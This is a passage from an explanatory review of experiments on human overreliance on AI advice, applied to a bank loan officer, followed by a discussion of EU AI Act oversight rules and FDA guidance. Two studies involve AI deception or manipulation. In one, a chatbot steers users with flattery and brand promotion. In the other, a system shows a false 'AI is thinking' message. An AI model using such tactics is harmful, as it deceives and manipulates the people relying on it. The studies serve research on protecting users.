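Asking people to reflect on the advice has worked less well. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for diabetics. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then received one of six kinds of support. Questions that prompted them to reflect on the AI's suggestion didn't reliably improve their accuracy, and neither did asking for their own feedback. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The abstract and the results section are also inconsistent about which other kinds of support worked.

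In the same experiment, participants who answered correctly before seeing wrong AI advice still abandoned their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%).

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied longer AI output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another had to consider what would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

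Overreliance was lowest in the group asked about assumptions, and the researchers conclude that this question reduced it most effectively. But the difference was reliable only in comparison with the "what if" group, which had the highest rate. The researchers did not show that either question was better than none. When they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who had considered assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with people who had no extra step. Until someone explains why the two analyses point in opposite directions, the experiment gives the bank no reason to add such a question. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful.

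A short warning may protect users from manipulative AI advice better than one they must answer in writing. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and promoting a brand. Without protection, they followed 71.7% of the recommendations it steered them toward. When a second program displayed a warning at the relevant moment, this fell to 53.7%. The researchers found no reliable reduction when people also had to write a reply to the warning.

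Writing the reply may have taken attention away from the recommendation, but the researchers didn't measure attention. With 30 people per group, they also can't rule out a small benefit from the written reply. Resisting a sales tactic also differs from spotting an honest mistake. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites other research which found that forcing steps can sometimes make automation bias worse and can contribute to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

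Answering first is the most practical step for the loan officer to try. It records her own view and needs no extra questions. Its main drawback is the time it takes, since she has to assess every file fully herself. She may also cling to her first answer, as the dermatologists did.

### Which source comes first

The bank could show the officer the evidence before the recommendation instead of demanding an answer. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how order affects shoppers. They showed 278 people descriptions of four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog lead. Participants then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, one after the other, in either order. After each stage, they rated the product and their willingness to buy it on five-point scales.

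The researchers made each summary positive or negative by reversing its judgements, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use". They also chose positive or negative reviews, and the summaries and reviews often conflicted.

According to the study's statistical model, a summary moved people's opinion of a product in the summary's direction by about 0.89 points on average when they read it first, but by only 0.39 when they read it second. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. An early summary therefore shaped people's opinions, but reading the reviews afterwards could still change them.

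Participants often didn't notice this influence. The summary influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in 15.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that telling people to be sceptical of AI might not help here, because the participants were already sceptical.

The experiment measured only influence, not mistakes, because a camera rating has no right answer. The bank could still easily test the idea by showing the officer the bakery's accounts before the recommendation to refuse. The recommendation may then sway her less, whether it is right or wrong, but the order will have no effect if she scrolls straight to the bottom of the screen.

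### Three interventions compared

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared several remedies in one experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice was deliberately wrong about half the time on the LSAT questions.

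One group saw ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw advice with highlights on the words to which the model had assigned low probability. The last group received an argument without its answer, or a calculation without its final step, so they had to work out the advice themselves.

The table covers only cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed. Advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved the answer, and as harmful otherwise. On the estimation task, any movement towards the AI's number counts as following it.

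| What people saw | LSAT: followed helpful advice | LSAT: rejected harmful advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: rejected harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

Leaving the answer implicit clearly reduced overreliance in the jar task, but it also increased underreliance. People rejected harmful advice 28 percentage points more often and followed helpful advice 24 points less often. On the LSAT questions, the two groups with highlighted words and implicit answers showed a similar pattern, although the drops in how often they followed helpful advice could be due to chance. Highlighting also reduced how often people adopted helpful estimates in full, from 47% to 30%.

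Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the software is right when it and the person disagree. If a loan officer responded as the LSAT participants did, with implicit answers she would lose 8 points when the software was right and gain 19 when it was wrong. Implicit answers would therefore help her only if the software were right in fewer than about 70% (19/27) of their disagreements. For highlighted words, the limit is about 56% (18/32).

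Now take a new officer who is right on 65% of files, with mistakes unrelated to those of the software, which is right on 80%. The software would be right in

0.80 × 0.35 / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) ≈ 68%

of their disagreements. Implicit answers would make almost no difference to her accuracy, and highlighted words would lower it.

The reminder was the only intervention that reliably improved the balance between helpful and harmful advice, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. Even that result is fragile, because it was barely significant (p = 0.04), the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them, and final accuracy didn't differ reliably between any of the groups. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer. Their participants typically finished in about ten minutes, whereas the loan officer would see the same sentence thousands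 of times.

The other two interventions had further drawbacks. When people had to finish the calculation themselves, they took nearly twice as long over the jar advice, relative to their first answer. People who saw highlighted words rated the advice less accurate and less helpful.

### Responding to the user's trust

A procedure that always encourages doubt will harm people who already doubt too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) therefore varied the procedure with each person's current trust. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice. After every case, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

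Doctors' trust in the AI after one case predicted their reliance on it in the next. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the system respond to these ratings. If trust was 4 or lower, it added an explanation supporting its answer, which in those cases reduced underreliance by 13–31% and improved final accuracy by 10–19%, depending on the task. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong, which in those cases reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Showing either kind of explanation all the time generally worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

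The researchers also tried slowing people down. A compulsory ten-second pause reduced overreliance when users' trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers displayed the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice, but it didn't help. The message was untrue, because the system did no extra processing.

Most of these tests used a simulated adviser. In a smaller test, 60 people answered the science questions with advice from an actual language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Half of them received explanations adapted to their level of trust.

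| Cases where the person and the model disagreed | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are among the larger improvements in research on reliance, but the people who reached high or low trust under one procedure may have differed from those who did so under the other, because earlier explanations can change later trust. Each group also had only 20 doctors or 30 lay participants.

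The bank would find the method hard to copy because the officer would have to rate her trust after every file, and she would adjust that trust without knowing which recommendations were right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's earlier results, but their estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 at best with the actual ratings and were poor at identifying high or low trust. High trust may also be justified. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose using trust measurements to manipulate people, which is the danger Li and colleagues saw in adjustable confidence scores.

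### Showing a recommendation only when it is likely to help

A mild way to hold back advice is for the software to describe the case without also recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

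For the bakery, the equivalent flag would be "short trading history" instead of "Refuse". The result is encouraging if the officer's own judgement is sound. If the software is usually better than she is, a flag that leaves her judgement unchanged also wastes good advice.

A stronger version is abstention, in which the software gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The bank might let the software decide the files above the threshold and send the rest to an officer, who would see no recommendation. The right threshold depends on what mistakes and reviews cost.

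Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank $4,000 on average, an officer's full review costs $200, and she decides 90% of files correctly. A review then costs

200 + 0.10 × 4,000 = $600

including her expected mistakes. If the software decides a file with confidence c, the expected cost is (1 − c) × 4,000. The two are equal at c = 85%. In general,

threshold = officer's accuracy − cost of a review / cost of an error

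which here is 0.90 − 200/4,000 = 0.85.

This works only if the score is well calibrated. Suppose the bank has 1,000 files and an overconfident score:

| Score shown | Files | Actual accuracy | Expected cost per file, by the score | Actual cost per file if the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 500 | 90% | $120 | $400 |
| 90% | 300 | 75% | $400 | $1,000 |
| 70% | 200 | 60% | $1,200 | $1,600 |

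With a threshold of 85%, the software decides the first 800 files and the officer reviews the other 200. The bank expects a total cost of $300,000 based on the scores. The true cost is 500 × 400 + 300 × 1,000 + 200 × 600 = $620,000, more than the $600,000 cost of having the officer review everything.

The scores still rank the files correctly, so the bank could fix the scheme by recalibrating them or raising the threshold above 90%. The software would then decide only the files in the first group, at a total cost of $500,000. Neither change would help if the scores didn't separate good recommendations from bad ones, however well calibrated they were.

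The formula also uses the same accuracy for the officer on every file. Zhang and colleagues' participants did worse where the model was unsure. If the officer did too, and got only 70% of the low-score files right, a review would cost 200 + 0.30 × 4,000 = $1,400. Accepting a well-calibrated recommendation with 70% confidence would then cost less, at $1,200. The bank would also want different thresholds for approvals and refusals, because a default costs more than a lost customer.

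Even a good threshold lets high-confidence errors through. In the example, 50 of the 500 files marked 97% are wrong, and nobody checks them. If the officer instead decided every file and the software showed no recommendation for the doubtful ones, she might assume a recommendation was safe because it appeared.

Designers could instead use a confidence threshold to choose when to make users think. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, and taking the AI's uncertainty into account. That would take less of users' time and annoy them less, but only if the confidence scores identified the right cases.

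### What the rules ask for

Lawmakers have mostly relied on the people who oversee AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and "remain aware" of automation bias. High-risk systems include those that assess whether individuals are creditworthy, so a loan to the bakery's owner personally would be a clearer case than a loan to an incorporated business.

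The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for uses such as credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether the duty already binds a bank depends on whether the postponement has become law.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses automation bias in its guidance on when clinical decision software counts as a regulated medical device. The 2022 version treated software that gives a risk score for a specific disease as a regulated device. The FDA argued that clinicians are more likely to overrely on software when it gives a single output rather than a list of options, and when they have little time. To avoid device regulation, software also had to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. In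 January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation, so its 2022 position on risk scores may no longer fully apply.

Of the two approaches, awareness fits the experiments less well and is the weaker remedy. The pilots with the false engine alert and the shoppers both misjudged how much a machine influenced them. In *AI Watchdog*, the warning changed people's behavior without reliably making them more aware of manipulation. Awareness and resistance can thus each occur without the other. Article 14 requires a working means of override as well as awareness, but an officer will use the override only if she notices that something is wrong.

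AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly notes that keeping a clinician in charge assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

The evidence for disclosure is somewhat stronger when it gives people something to check, such as the links to sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment. This favours the FDA's emphasis on independent review. The experiments with prediction sets don't settle whether the FDA's concern about single outputs is justified. The only support for a general notice that the software can make mistakes is the fragile evidence from Bo and colleagues' test of a reminder.

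A bank could test whether officers catch mistakes by slipping files with known outcomes and deliberately wrong recommendations into their training queue, then counting how many recommendations each officer corrects and how much good advice she rejects. A notice or an override button doesn't provide this information. Paying people for accuracy helped in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, so the bank might also reward officers who do well on the test. A regulator could ask for the two counts instead of a statement that the bank has told officers about automation bias.
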